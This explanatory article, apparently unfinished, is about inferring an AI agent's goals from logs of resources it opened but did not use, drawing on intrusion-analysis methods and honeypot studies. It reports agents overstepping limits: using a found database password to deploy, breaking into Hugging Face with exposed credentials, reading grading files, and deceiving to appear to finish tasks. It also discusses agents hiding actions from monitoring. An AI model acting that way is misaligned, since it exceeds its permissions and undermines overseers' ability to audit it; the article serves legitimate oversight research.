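# Inferring an AI agent's goals from what it explored but did not exploit

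## What does it mean to infer an agent's goal from what it looked at?

Goal inference is the attempt to work out what someone or something is trying to achieve from what it does. Detectives do this, as do security analysts who study break-ins to computer networks. Developers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, now face the same problem. Records of agents at work show them opening files, reading passwords or contacting systems that the task did not need, and sometimes doing nothing further with what they found. When an agent reads a password but never uses it, its goal is hard to infer. The agent may have been seeking access and then changed course, picked up the password by accident in a broad search, or only been finding out what was there.

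### Agents and the records they leave

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which developers call a scaffold or harness. The model can only produce text, so the scaffold reads that text for requests to use a tool (run a command, open a file, fetch a web page), carries them out and returns the results. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the output or error message, and repeats until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. A run can take anywhere from a few calls to thousands. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) write in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* that an agent differs from a chatbot with tools because it determines for itself how to accomplish the task. This freedom lets it take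 side actions, which are actions neither requested in the task nor plainly needed to complete it.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" interchangeably for the complete record of an attempt at a task. OpenAI's *Trace grading* also counts reasoning steps as part of a trace. For inferring goals, though, it helps to distinguish a trace from a transcript. A trace, in the narrower sense, records what the agent did, including its commands and requests, the files it opened and the results returned. A transcript is the developer's record of one run, and it usually adds the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. When somebody else's agent visits a server, the server's owner has at most a trace.

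Even a transcript has gaps, because its smallest unit is a single action. If an agent runs a script that reads private keys and uploads them, the transcript shows one command. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) therefore record agents from the operating system, logging every program started, file opened and host contacted. In one run, code that the agent's own record listed as one action connected to Crossref, a database of publications, 35 times to look up seven titles. They also note that some model providers return the reasoning only in encrypted form, so the customer can see the agent's actions but can't read its reasoning.

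"Exploit" can also be confusing, because it means different things in security and in reinforcement learning. In security, to exploit a weakness or a piece of access is to use it. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, exploiting means choosing the option known to give the most reward, and exploring means trying an option whose reward is uncertain. An agent that finds a password and doesn't use it has exploited nothing in the security sense, but it may still be exploiting in the reinforcement-learning sense by sticking to a repair method that already works. "Exploit" on its own is best kept for the security meaning, and "unused opening" can refer to access, a credential or a weakness that an agent found but did not use.

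### Task, sub-goal, disposition

"The agent's goal" can refer to several things, which call for different evidence. The most visible is the assigned task, which somebody wrote down, usually without stating its limits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of stating those limits in the prompt. They ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with the model GLM-4.6 on 76 harmless tasks, each in two versions that were identical except that one included a block of text stating what the user permitted. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of the tasks without the block and in none with it. Some behavior that seems to reveal a hidden aim may therefore come from a wrong guess about what the user would allow.

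A sub-goal is something the agent tries to achieve on the way to something else. *General agents contain world models* (2025) formally defines a sequence of sub-goals as an ordered list in which the agent must achieve each one before the next. Instruction following fits this definition. The user may dictate the steps, but an agent working alone picks many of them itself, and "get past this login" can become a sub-goal even though nobody asked for it. Such a sub-goal should end when the run does.

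A disposition is a longer-lasting tendency, which the model carries from one task to the next whatever the instructions. The standard small example is CoinRun, a video game in which a player collects a coin at the right-hand end of each level. Researchers trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin, and the agent ran past it to the end of the level. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what the agent did, since it behaved the same way when the coin lay directly in front of it. Nobody could have told this from the original levels, because "get the coin" and "reach the end" produce identical play there. Abel and Ho (2026) raise the general problem in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, where they ask whether different representations of a goal capture the same behaviour. Although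 a single run can support a claim about a sub-goal, a claim about a disposition needs runs across tasks in which the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour.

### One file, opened for three reasons

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing software test, and the test then passes. The trace shows that while working on the
 repair, the agent opened a file containing a deployment key but never used the key, which lets anyone who has it publish new versions of the company's software to customers.

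One possible explanation is that the agent opened the file to get the key. The test needed to reach a server that had refused the agent's login, and a stronger credential might have worked. Before the agent tried the key, an error message showed that the only problem was a wrong date in the test, so the agent no longer needed the key. Under this explanation, opening the file was an instrumental action, which an agent takes because it helps reach a particular further goal. We would expect the agent to stop taking such an action once it no longer helps. If the developer had said at the start that the server would reject this key, we would expect the agent not to open the file.

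Or the agent was looking for every place where the project mentions the failing test, and it ran a crude search that printed the contents of the whole folder, which happened to include the key file. Opening the key file was then an incidental action, a by-product of the search method. An agent with the same goal but a different method, such as a search tool that returns only matching lines of source code, should not open the key file.

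In the remaining version, the agent is new to the project. It listed the folder, opened the files with unclear names, and moved on once it knew what they were. An agent takes this kind of exploratory action to learn what is there, without a settled use for the information, so it should not take the action if it already has that information, for example from an accurate inventory of the folder.

The trace can be identical in all these versions. They differ in how the agent would have behaved had circumstances been different, an idea that Ward and colleagues make precise. By their definition, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. Alice waters her plants, but would stop if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends the growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire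 destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would not start the fire if the money were guaranteed. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would start the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there.

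Since nobody can inspect an agent's reasons directly, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, in which an experimenter fixes an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that acts optimally under every change to its surroundings and changes course only when doing so is strictly better. Language models meet these conditions only roughly, at best. In one of the paper's own examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make a bomb. More likely, the added sentence drew attention to what the text was, so an edit meant to remove one reason for translating it also gave GPT-4 a reason to refuse.

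The classes overlap because information is useful. Knowing how a project is laid out helps an agent repair it, so an exploratory look is instrumental in a loose sense. It differs only in that the agent has no settled use for what it finds. The tests can fail to separate the classes too. If the experimenter hands over the key itself, neither an agent that wanted the key nor one that was only looking around still needs the file. An inventory therefore has to describe the file without revealing its contents. An agent can also have several reasons for one choice. Ward and colleagues imagine a donor who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, but who would keep the money if giving brought only one of these benefits. Their full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that together explain the choice.

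An agent can also keep responding to something that is no longer useful out of habit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed a language-model agent in a grid world where it needed a key to open a door. The researchers then removed the door, so the key had no use. The key still influenced the agent, which performed slightly worse even though the task was simpler. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An agent that opens a deployment-key file might be acting on a similar habit, in which case a negative result on the instrumental test wouldn't show that it was exploring.

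The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation in the trace alone supports one explanation over another. It is the observation's probability under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. If an observation occurs eight times in ten under one explanation and twice in ten under the other, the ratio is four, and seeing it multiplies the odds in favour of the first explanation by four. A ratio of one leaves the odds unchanged. If the agent is about equally likely to open the key file under all three explanations, seeing it do so doesn't help us tell which one is true, however alarming it looks.

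### What hangs on the answer

Someone deciding whether to deploy the model would respond differently to each explanation. If the agent opened the key incidentally, the deployer should improve the search tool or move the key out of the folder. If the agent was exploring, the deployer should expect it to read whatever it can reach and set its access accordingly. If the agent opened the key for instrumental reasons, that is more worrying, because it left the key unused only when it found an easier repair, and it may not find one on a harder task.

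Agents have gone further and used credentials they found. In one of the tests by Qu and colleagues, the user asked for a service to be deployed on a staging server, a rehearsal copy of the real system. Claude Code, running GLM-4.6, searched the command history for a database password, copied it into a configuration file and ran the deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using some exposed credentials. They did this to solve their evaluation tasks, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

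The word "instrumental" leaves open which further goal the action serves. If the agent opened the file because the model tends to gather access for later, the model would pose the same danger in every other job, and tidying one project would not remove it. The record so far makes this the less likely reading. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, studied the internal agents of four leading developers. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived in order to finish, or to appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. These findings are a reasonable basis for an initial estimate, though they rest largely on incidents that companies noticed and chose to report.

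### Why evaluators read logs as well as scores

In the invented case the test passed, so a scorer, the program that decides whether an agent passed a test task, would have recorded only a success. The staging deployment also counted as complete. Kirgis and colleagues argue that such scores mislead in three ways: shortcuts and faulty tasks distort them, they may fail to predict performance in real use, and they can hide dangerous actions. For example, they found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, which tests agents as customer-service staff. Removing those tasks raised the average rate at which 13 agents succeeded on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same, but the logs showed that simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy roughly four times as often.

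Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent's route to success matters because a benchmark exists to predict behaviour elsewhere. They are replying to the objection that an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. A stronger, practical objection is that long logs require automated readers, which make mistakes. Dubois and colleagues searched transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" to find refusals, but missed those worded differently and discovered the gap only by reading transcripts by hand. They recommend manual reading before any automated scan.

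Side actions are common enough in successful runs to justify the effort. For *AgentSpy*, two of Bühler and colleagues independently inspected the records of 88 task-model pairings in which all three runs had passed. They flagged 16 pairings (18.2%) for activity unrelated to the task. Eight involved unrequested network access, six involved reading the grading files, and five involved the agent exploring its surroundings, with some pairings in more than one group. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised extra actions in 19.51% of cases across 10,000 runs, but this figure measures something different because *SNARE* generates harmless tasks designed to provoke such actions, while the tasks in *AgentSpy* came from an ordinary benchmark.

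Such counts also don't sort actions by purpose. Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if it falls outside what the user authorised and either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive location, such as a folder of login keys. If the deployment-key file were on the list, their rule would flag all three versions of the story.

Detecting an agent's action is easier than explaining it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so routine log checks could have caught every case. But the two inspectors in the *AgentSpy* study, who had a full operating-system record, still turned to the agent's own transcript whenever its intent was unclear.

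## How do intrusion analysts work out what an attacker wanted?

Analysts who investigate break-ins by people work from traces the intruder left behind, such as server logs, malicious files and network addresses. They seldom have all of these traces, and they have no transcript. Many organise the evidence with the intrusion kill chain, the Diamond Model or MITRE ATT&CK. These frameworks were developed to help stop future attacks, so they cover the attacker's goals in much less detail than how an attack proceeds.

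### The kill chain

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) divides an intrusion into seven stages that an attacker must complete in order. During reconnaissance, the attacker chooses targets, for instance by collecting email addresses from conference websites. During weaponization, the attacker hides malicious code in something deliverable, such as a PDF, and during delivery, gets it to the victim. At the exploitation stage, the code runs, usually through a software weakness. Installation puts a backdoor on the machine so that the attacker can return, and command and control connects the backdoor to the attacker's own server. The final stage is "actions on objectives", when the attacker does what the operation was for, which is usually copying data out of the network.

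An analyst starts with whatever piece of the attack triggered the alert, assumes that the earlier stages succeeded, and reconstructs them. If a defence stopped the attack, the analyst also works out what would have happened next, for example by examining the attachment of a blocked email to see what it would have installed. The result is a table listing the measures that could detect, block or deceive the attacker at each stage.

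Analysts infer intent from what the attacker does in the last stage of an intrusion, called actions on objectives, and from comparing intrusions over months or years. Hutchins and colleagues advise them to look at which people and technologies the attacker keeps targeting and at any data the attacker took. In their case study, their employer, the defence company Lockheed Martin, caught three malicious emails in March 2009. One carried a nomination form copied from an aerospace institute's website, and another, a day later, advertised a missile defence conference. The third arrived on 23 March with the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup" and used a PowerPoint flaw that Microsoft did not yet know about. Defenders blocked all three, so the entry for actions on objectives is "N/A" each time, and any inference about intent depends largely on comparing the intrusions.

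The lures in the first two emails suggest an interest in people who work on aerospace and defence. The celebrity email alone doesn't suggest this, but it installed the same backdoor as the others and came through the same network address as the second, so an analyst can link it to the same campaign and interpret it with the other two in mind. Hutchins and colleagues make the link but don't name a goal.

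An unused opening also lacks a last stage, but in the 2009 case a defence broke the chain, whereas nothing prevented the agent in the deployment-key example from using the key. The kill chain has no entry for an intruder who could have continued and didn't. Working forward from the key would show what damage it allowed, which is useful for judging the danger but not much use for inferring the aim. Hutchins and colleagues also note that some intruders want access to a machine only as a stepping stone to others, so an intruder who takes nothing may still have achieved their aim.

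### The Diamond Model

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) breaks an intrusion into events. In each event, an adversary uses a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. The paper draws these four main features as the corners of a diamond. The analyst adds details such as the event's time, phase, result and required resources, and gives each entry a confidence level. Knowing one corner can help the analyst find the others. For example, if malware on a victim's computer contains a web address, firewall logs may show which other computers have contacted that address.

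The analyst next arranges the events into an activity thread, a diagram whose arrows show which events made others possible and what each one supplied. In one worked example, an attacker controls a network administrator's computer at one company and uses it to send a malicious email to another company's chief research officer. The attacker must have had the officer's address, but no recorded event supplied it. The analyst therefore adds a hypothetical event, in which the attacker read the administrator's contact list, and checks the computer's logs for it.

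In that example, a later action explains the earlier exploration. In the deployment-key case, however, reading the file supplied a credential that no later event required. An activity thread would show this clearly, which the kill chain can't do, but it wouldn't explain why the file was read.

Caltagirone and colleagues call intent critical but don't make it a top-level feature of an event. They put it in a supplementary field about the relationship between adversary and victim, where the analyst asks what the adversary needs that this victim can provide. Much of the answer comes from which victims the adversary chooses, what those victims have in common, and how hard the adversary tries to keep access. A "victim of opportunity" owns a machine the attackers would barely notice losing, while a "victim of interest" owns one they would spend effort to get back into. Caltagirone and colleagues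 also mention an intruder who gets in, decides there is nothing of value and leaves, which is close to an agent exploring an opening without exploiting it.

This kind of persistence can appear in an agent's trace. Suppose an agent tries to open the key file but lacks permission. If it changes the permissions and tries again, that is better evidence that it wants the contents than if it moves on to the next file.

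Repetition is a less reliable guide to an AI agent's goals than to a human attacker's. Caltagirone and colleagues describe deducing intent as a problem to solve by analysing groups of similar events, and warn that one mistaken inclusion can lead analysts to wrongly include others. Repeated targeting by people is informative partly because it takes effort. An agent's habits take almost no effort, and every copy of a model shares them. If a thousand runs of the same model all open key files, the cause could be a crude search command that the model tends to use. Such a pattern rules out a one-off accident, but incidental actions can recur as reliably as purposeful ones.

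The Diamond Model also takes it as an axiom that every intrusion event is a step towards an intended goal. That is reasonable once someone has established that there was an intrusion. But with an AI agent's side actions, the dispute is over whether they were steps towards a goal, so applying the axiom would assume the answer.

### ATT&CK

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour compiled largely from public incident reports. ATT&CK separates tactics, the reasons for actions, from techniques, the ways of carrying them out (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). An analyst matches an observed action to a technique, which is listed under one or more tactics. MITRE currently lists 15 tactics, each worded as something the adversary "is trying to" do. Under Credential Access, for example, the adversary is trying to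 steal account names and passwords.

The analyst often has to know the attacker's goal to choose the label for an action. Strom and colleagues give the example of an intruder who deletes files. The deletion belongs with the techniques for evading defences if the purpose was to avoid detection, but under Impact if it was to destroy data. The same problem arises when an agent reads a deployment key. An analyst who files this under Credential Access has already decided that the agent wanted the key, and so can't cite the label as evidence that it did.

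ATT&CK includes a tactic called Discovery, which MITRE describes as learning about a system and its network. This helps adversaries orient themselves before they decide how to act, and it is nearly the definition of an exploratory action. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, tactics have no fixed order and a single intrusion may not include them all, so the catalogue does not require a last stage. An early version treated collecting data as part of exfiltration, which means removing data from the network. MITRE later separated the two, partly because an intruder may collect data well before removing it, so an analyst can now record collection on its own.

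Strom and colleagues are cautious about drawing conclusions from a single action. For example, intruders run `ipconfig`, a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings, to learn about a network, but technicians also run it to repair a connection. Where the command is common, they suggest that recording its use may be enough. In the previous section's terms, its likelihood ratio is close to one. They also advise against identifying a group from its techniques alone, because many groups share them.

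### Making the explanations compete

Intelligence agencies have a method for choosing between explanations called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described it in a chapter of his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), and the National Academies call it perhaps the best-known structured technique for analysts. Heuer wanted to correct the habit of picking a likely answer and then collecting evidence for it, because most of that evidence usually fits the rival answers too.

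The method has eight steps. The analyst first lists the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who think differently, and then lists the evidence, including anything expected but missing. Next, the analyst draws a table with explanations across the top and evidence down the side, fills it in row by row by judging how well each item fits every explanation, and deletes the rows that don't help distinguish between them. Heuer calls an item's ability to do this its diagnosticity. For example, a high temperature shows a doctor that a patient is ill but hardly helps to identify the illness.

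The analyst waits until the fifth step to read down the columns, mainly to reject explanations. The best explanation is usually the one with the least evidence against it, because an analyst can list many facts that fit almost any reasonable explanation. In the last three steps, the analyst checks which few pieces of evidence the conclusion depends on, reports how likely each explanation is, and states what future observations would change the assessment.

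The table below applies this to the deployment-key case, with some invented details added to the trace.

| Evidence in the trace | Instrumental | Incidental | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opened the key file | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The agent never used the key | Weakly against | Fits | Fits |
| The server had just refused the agent's login | Fits | No bearing | No bearing |
| The agent's command named this file alone | Fits | Strongly against | Fits |
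| A file listing had already told the agent what the file was | Fits | No bearing | Against |

The top row doesn't help distinguish between the explanations, so it can be dropped. In the remaining rows, the incidental explanation has a strong mark against it and the exploratory explanation has an ordinary one. The instrumental explanation ranks first because it has only a weak mark against it, since an agent that wanted the key might have found an easier repair first.

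The sixth step shows how easily this conclusion could change. A script that loops through a folder might log a separate command for each file, in which case the command that named the key file would no longer count against the incidental explanation. The exploratory explanation would become plausible again if the listing was no longer in the model's context window when it opened the file. Without the added details, the table has only its top two rows, which are weak evidence against the instrumental explanation.

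Heuer distinguishes an unproven explanation, which has no evidence for it, from a disproved one, which has evidence against it. Before India's nuclear tests of 1998, American intelligence had reported no sign that India would test soon. Heuer objected that if India had been hiding its preparations, analysts could not have expected to see signs of them. Similarly, the fact that an agent never used a key counts against the instrumental explanation only to the extent that an agent that wanted the key would have used it by then. If the agent no longer needed the key a minute after finding it, not using it is weak evidence against that explanation.

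The table also shows a flaw in the method. The refused login is probably the best clue in the table, since a refusal gives the agent a reason to look for a stronger credential. But it contradicts neither of the other explanations, so an analyst who counts only the marks against each explanation will ignore it. An analyst can fix this with Heuer's optional refinement, entering in each cell the probability of seeing that evidence if the explanation were true. The ratio of two cells in a row is then a likelihood ratio, so the refused login counts as evidence.

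### Tests of the method

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the technique on 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation. Half were randomly assigned to a half-day course in the technique, and the rest worked as they liked. Each analyst had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics, such as language, was in each tribe. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, which had a 46% probability by Bayes' theorem.

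Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose the correct tribe (36%), as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33%). Guessing would have produced 25%. The training did change how people worked, since 20 trained analysts took some account of diagnosticity, compared with eight untrained analysts. But only five trained analysts followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each tribe. Nine trained analysts reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table. Dhami and colleagues could check 16 untrained analysts for this mismatch and found it in none of them.

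Base rates, meaning how common each possibility is before any evidence, seem to have mattered a great deal. The Conda made up 30% of the population and the Acanda 5%, while their final probabilities were 46% and 8%. The evidence multiplied both probabilities by roughly one and a half, so the Conda were a better answer than the Acanda almost entirely because there were six times as many of them. Heuer's procedure includes no instruction about base rates, and only three trained analysts used them, compared with 13 untrained ones.

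This makes the experiment a hard test for the method, but also a narrow one. Heuer mainly hoped the method would lead analysts to consider explanations they might otherwise miss, and the experiment didn't test this because the task supplied all four explanations. With about 25 people in each group, it could also have missed a moderate benefit. Dhami and colleagues reply that a technique that doesn't help with tidy, reliable numbers is unlikely to help with the murkier evidence of real cases.

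Other studies also give the method little support. Dhami and colleagues describe an earlier study of 24 people in which the method reduced bias among novices but not among those with experience in analysis. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020), Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 people cases with sources of varying reliability. The probabilities given by people who used the method were no more coherent than those given by people who used no technique.

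The table is still worth keeping as a record of the reasoning, because a colleague can see which cell they disagree with, but the counting rule is not worth keeping. The missing base rates are also a serious gap for anyone studying agents, since nobody has measured how often agents open such files to get a key and how often they are only looking around. Suppose the evidence fits an instrumental reading twice as well as an exploratory one, but agents open such files ten times as often to look around as to get a key. The odds are then still five to one in favour of exploration.

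### Planted evidence

All these methods can fail when someone plants misleading evidence. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware spread through the organisers' computers and made them unusable. The Games' website went down and some visitors could not print their tickets. Researchers named the malware Olympic Destroyer and within days found similarities to the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups.

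The strongest clue pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group. Windows programs often contain a small block of data called the Rich header, which lists the tools used to build them. The header in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from earlier Lazarus malware. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then noticed that the header listed a compiler from the 1990s, but the program referred to a Microsoft component that did not exist when that compiler came out, which meant somebody had copied the header in. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged officers of Russia's military intelligence service with the attack and accused them of imitating Lazarus code.

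An exact match of this sort would almost never happen by chance, so the likelihood ratio strongly favors Lazarus over another group whose header matched by coincidence. But the ratio is about one when the alternative is a group that copied Lazarus, since a copied header matches just as well. Analysts who didn't consider forgery would have been confident and wrong. Heuer recommends keeping deception on the list of possible explanations until a systematic search has failed to find it, and he suggests noting beside each item of evidence how easily someone could have faked it.

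The forged evidence made it hard to tell who the attackers were, but the wrecked computers still showed that they wanted to disrupt the Games. Their reason depended on who they were, and Russia had its own motive, because the Olympic authorities had barred its team from competing under the national flag over doping. An opening that an attacker finds but doesn't use leaves no damage to examine, so an analyst has to rely more on circumstantial clues that are easy to plant.

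With agents, the tester is the person most likely to plant something, such as a false credential left where an agent will find it. An agent that recognises the trap might leave the credential alone, and its trace could look exactly like that of an agent with no interest in it. The table should also include deliberate concealment by the agent. METR's list of incidents contains no effective tampering with monitoring or evidence, but it could only include incidents that somebody had noticed.

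## What have studies of human intruders shown about looking without taking?

Researchers often study intruders by setting up a honeypot, a decoy system or account meant to be broken into. A honeypot records visitors who look around and leave as well as those who steal something. But the researchers seldom learn who the visitors were, so they have to guess at motives. Some have instead hired skilled hackers to attack a simulated network. In those experiments the researchers know the goal because they set it, but the hackers don't risk prison as real intruders do.

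### Logging in and doing nothing

Onaolapo, Mariconti and Stringhini (2016), in *What Happens After You Are Pwnd*, created 100 Gmail accounts for the staff of an invented company. They filled each account with 200 to 300 emails from the failed energy company Enron, with the names and dates changed. They leaked 50 of the passwords on paste sites (where anyone can publish text), 30 on hacking forums, and 20 through password-stealing malware. For seven months, hidden scripts reported whenever a visitor opened, starred, drafted or sent an email.

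The scripts and Gmail's activity pages recorded 326 separate visits to 90 of the accounts. Onaolapo and colleagues sorted these visits into four overlapping types. "Hijackers" changed the password (36 visits), "gold diggers" looked for sensitive information (82 visits), and "spammers" sent email from eight accounts. In the remaining 224 visits (69%), "curious" visitors logged in and did nothing else that the scripts could detect.

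The word "curious" describes a motive, but the researchers assigned it based only on behaviour. They assume that these visitors were checking whether the password worked, but concede that some may have been experienced criminals who noticed that the account was fake, perhaps from the lack of new mail. Most of the curious visitors kept returning over many days, which suggests that they hoped to get something from the account eventually.

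The accounts leaked through malware suggest another explanation. Visits to them jumped about 30 days after the leak and again after 100 days. The visitors in these bursts searched for sensitive information, whereas all the earlier visitors had been "curious". Onaolapo and colleagues suggest that the thieves may have sold the passwords in the meantime. If so, at least some of the early logins were probably by a seller checking the accounts before the sale, which would make them instrumental actions. But nobody traced a sale, and the same thieves may have come back.

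In *Picky Attackers*, Barron and Nikiforakis (2017) ran 102 honeypots that imitated servers, and they leaked the passwords for 18 of them on forums and paste sites. Of the attackers who got into those 18 honeypots, 19% did nothing after logging in. Barron and Nikiforakis suggest that these people were testing the password and had either become suspicious or put off a closer look, but the researchers had no way to tell which.

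Another 16% used the server only to relay internet traffic, which hides where the traffic comes from. This was much more common in an earlier round of the experiment, when the honeypots let in anyone who tried up to three passwords. Attackers tried to relay traffic in about two-thirds of the roughly 211,000 successful logins in that round, and half of the addresses that did so never ran a command. They wanted the server's connection and were using it, but in a log of commands and opened files they would seem to have logged in, touched nothing and left.

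### Openings that pass to someone else

In the second round, attackers had to guess a fairly common password. Barron and Nikiforakis found that 256 internet addresses got in after more than five failed attempts, evidently by trial and error, and only 12 of them went on to run any commands. Another 175 addresses got in after five or fewer failed attempts, and 158 of them ran commands.

This is probably because one machine guesses passwords and records the ones that work, and then a person or another program logs in from a different address to use them. Some of those who seemed to know the password already may just have guessed it, since the passwords were popular ones, but luck wouldn't explain why this group was so much more active once inside. Of the 40 sessions in this round that appeared to involve a human typing, 39 came from this group.

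When a machine guesses a credential and leaves, its own record shows access that was never used. But someone did use that access, and their activity appears in a different record. So an analyst who sees that an intruder never used a credential also needs to know whether the intruder could have passed it on.

### What intruders search for

Visitors who search leave better evidence of what they want. In *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion*, Bursztein, Benko and colleagues (2014) studied Google accounts that had been taken over by a person rather than an automated program. They used Google's own logs, so they could see much more than outside researchers can. Hijackers spent three minutes on average looking through a mailbox, then either began to exploit it or left. If the mailbox looked promising, they spent another 15 to 20 minutes working out how to make money from it.

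A temporary experiment also recorded what hijackers typed into the search box. The most common term was "wire transfer", at 14.4% of searches, followed by "bank" at 11.9%. "Password" made up only 0.6%. Someone who was just curious about the owner would have little reason to type "wire transfer", so these searches are much more likely if the hijackers wanted money. The messages they sent also fit this motive. In a sample of 200 fraudulent messages from hijacked accounts, 65% were scams, typically a plea for money from a supposedly stranded friend, and 35% tried to steal more passwords.

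The messages come only from accounts that hijackers exploited, and the researchers couldn't confirm whether any of the searches led to fraud. Bursztein and colleagues say hijackers left other accounts alone because they weren't valuable enough. That is plausible, but the researchers defined the assessment phase as ending when the hijacker either took some action or logged out, so a hijacker who became suspicious or had to stop for some other reason would look the same as one who decided the account was worthless. The main sample of 575 accounts is also poorly suited to finding abandoned ones, because Google chose them from owners' requests to recover their accounts, and an owner may never notice a hijacker who searches a mailbox and leaves it unchanged.

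The best support for the Google explanation comes from how the hijackers worked. Google briefly monitored five of them. They started work at about the same time each day, took a synchronised one-hour lunch break and were mostly inactive at weekends. They also used the same tools and followed the same timetable for processing new passwords. People who treat hijacking as an office job probably do abandon accounts because the accounts aren't worth their time. If nothing else were known about an intruder, three minutes of searching would be weaker evidence of this motive.

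Onaolapo and colleagues couldn't see what visitors searched for, so they tried to infer it from words that were much more prominent in the emails visitors had opened than in the mailboxes as a whole. The top ten included "bitcoin", "account" and "payment", and the researchers concluded that visitors had searched for financial information. But the Enron emails never mentioned bitcoin, which didn't exist when they were written. The word came from a blackmailer who used some of the accounts to write to people exposed by the leak from Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people, and who left unsent drafts behind. Later visitors who opened these drafts may have found them by searching, but they could equally have clicked on the drafts folder.

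*Email Babel* (2017), another study that used decoy mailboxes, notes that its system could detect whether someone had opened an email but not whether they had read it.

Barron and Nikiforakis tested whether the files on a server affect what intruders do. Some of their servers had no user files, some had randomly generated ones, and some had a realistic set of folders, including one named IMPORTANT. The researchers sorted visitors into people and bots, mainly by looking for corrected typing errors and uneven gaps between keystrokes. This method matched their manual classification in all 50 sessions they checked.

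Of the 61 sessions in which a visitor looked in users' folders, 59 involved people. These visitors ran more commands on the servers with realistic files, so what they found seems to have affected how long they stayed. Bots behaved much the same whatever files were on the server. One script, which downloaded and ran a series of programs, appeared 1,457 times.

Visitors who responded to the files were interested in them, but perhaps only idly. One person tried to copy a whole folder called "situation_baghdad_047581", which looks like an attempt to steal it. Others opened a document or two and left. Barron and Nikiforakis say these people may have been curious or planning a theft. The researchers checked which visitors were human but had no way to confirm their motives.

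### Intruders with a known goal

The Tularosa study hired professional red-teamers, people whom organisations pay to test their networks by attacking them. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes the design, and *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results for 123 participants. Each participant spent a day attacking a private copy of a network with 50 real computers. The researchers told them to act as a sophisticated group collecting information for a later operation, and to report what they learned to imaginary teammates as they went.

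Two of the four groups had 50 decoys added to their network, fake machines that answered scans like real ones but could not be broken into. Separately, two groups were told that there might be deception on the network and two were not.

Among the participants who faced decoys, those given this warning made more contact with the decoys, but fewer of them tried to log in to one. Of the 30 warned participants, 11 attempted to log in to at least one decoy, compared with 22 of the 30 who weren't warned. The warned participants set off about 17,900 contact alerts each, against 12,700 for the others, and touched their first decoy after 12 minutes rather than 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned group was hunting for the deception. One participant in that group reported having "wasted a lot of time" on this.

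Both groups had the same assigned goal and identical networks, so a difference in goals can't explain the result. A single warning led to more looking and fewer attempts to get in. Someone who compared the traces without knowing about the warning might have concluded that the warned group was less interested in breaking in.

Only one participant in the study correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys. Some participants who had the warning but no decoys still blamed their failures on deception, and one described the network as "filled with deception". An intruder can therefore leave a real opening alone because they suspect a trap that doesn't exist. If asked, they would honestly give a reason that no outsider could have worked out from the network alone.

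The participants were not criminals, and they had only one day for work that usually takes them much longer. The number of live reports also ranged from none to 304 messages per person. More importantly for goal inference, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues did not test whether outside analysts could work out the participants' goal from their commands, although the experiment provides the ground truth such a test would need.

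### How often thieves leave things alone

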